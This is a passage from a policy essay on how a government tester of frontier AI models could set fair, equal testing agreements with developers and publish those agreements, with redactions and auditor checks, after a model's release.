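A tester short of staff could offer full agreements only for models likely to exceed a previous high score, and cover minor updates under the original model's agreement. Research centres of the kind the Federation of American Scientists suggests already have technical staff and secure facilities. If the tester is still short of staff, it should refuse new agreements instead of signing protocols it can't carry out, particularly if a missed deadline would let the developer release the model.

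### Unequal terms between developers

Two developers with equally capable models could get different limits because one had better negotiators, and an easier test would be worth a lot of money to the company that got it. The White House discussed its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and a start-up is unlikely to get the same access.

The standard protocol suggested earlier for small developers would help here too, if the tester allowed changes only for relevant differences between models. For example, a model with downloadable weights might face a lower limit than one available only through the developer's servers. A developer's size or political connections would not justify a change. If the tester relaxed a limit for one developer, it should offer the same limit to every developer whose model presents the same risk.

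Identical terms would not always be fair, though. Suppose the tester finds a fault in the test after one developer has passed, and corrects it before testing the next developer's model. The second developer then faces a harder test than the first did, but using the faulty test again would repeat the mistake. The tester could instead retest the first model on the corrected tasks and treat both scores alike.

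### Publishing agreements after release

Publication is the main check on favouritism that doesn't depend on the tester policing itself. The Next Web points out that under a voluntary scheme with classified scoring and no settled rules on disclosure, the public has to trust both the companies and the government. After the FDA approves a drug, it publishes much of its review, so outsiders can see what it thought of the main trial. A tester could similarly publish each agreement soon after the model's release, with the pass criteria, the result, any amendments and the reasons for them.

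Publishing the agreement would let other developers compare terms and let researchers see whether the limits rose as models improved. It would also discourage testers from writing vague conclusions, since readers could check them against the agreed criteria.

The tester would have to leave some things out of its public report. Sealed tasks must stay secret if it wants to use them again, and a detailed record of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it. Attackers can use even a bare score to choose which model to try first. The tester could give the full file to cleared congressional staff or an independent auditor and publish a shorter version. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October 2026, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could confirm that the short version matches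 the full one, although an auditor chosen by the tester would be more convincing than one the developer pays.

The agreement should set a publication date that applies even if the developer abandons the model, perhaps six months after the test, with a short extension if a serious security flaw is still unfixed. If agreements were published only when a model was released, those for models that failed and never reached the public would stay hidden. Outsiders who saw only the passes couldn't tell a demanding test from one that nobody could fail.
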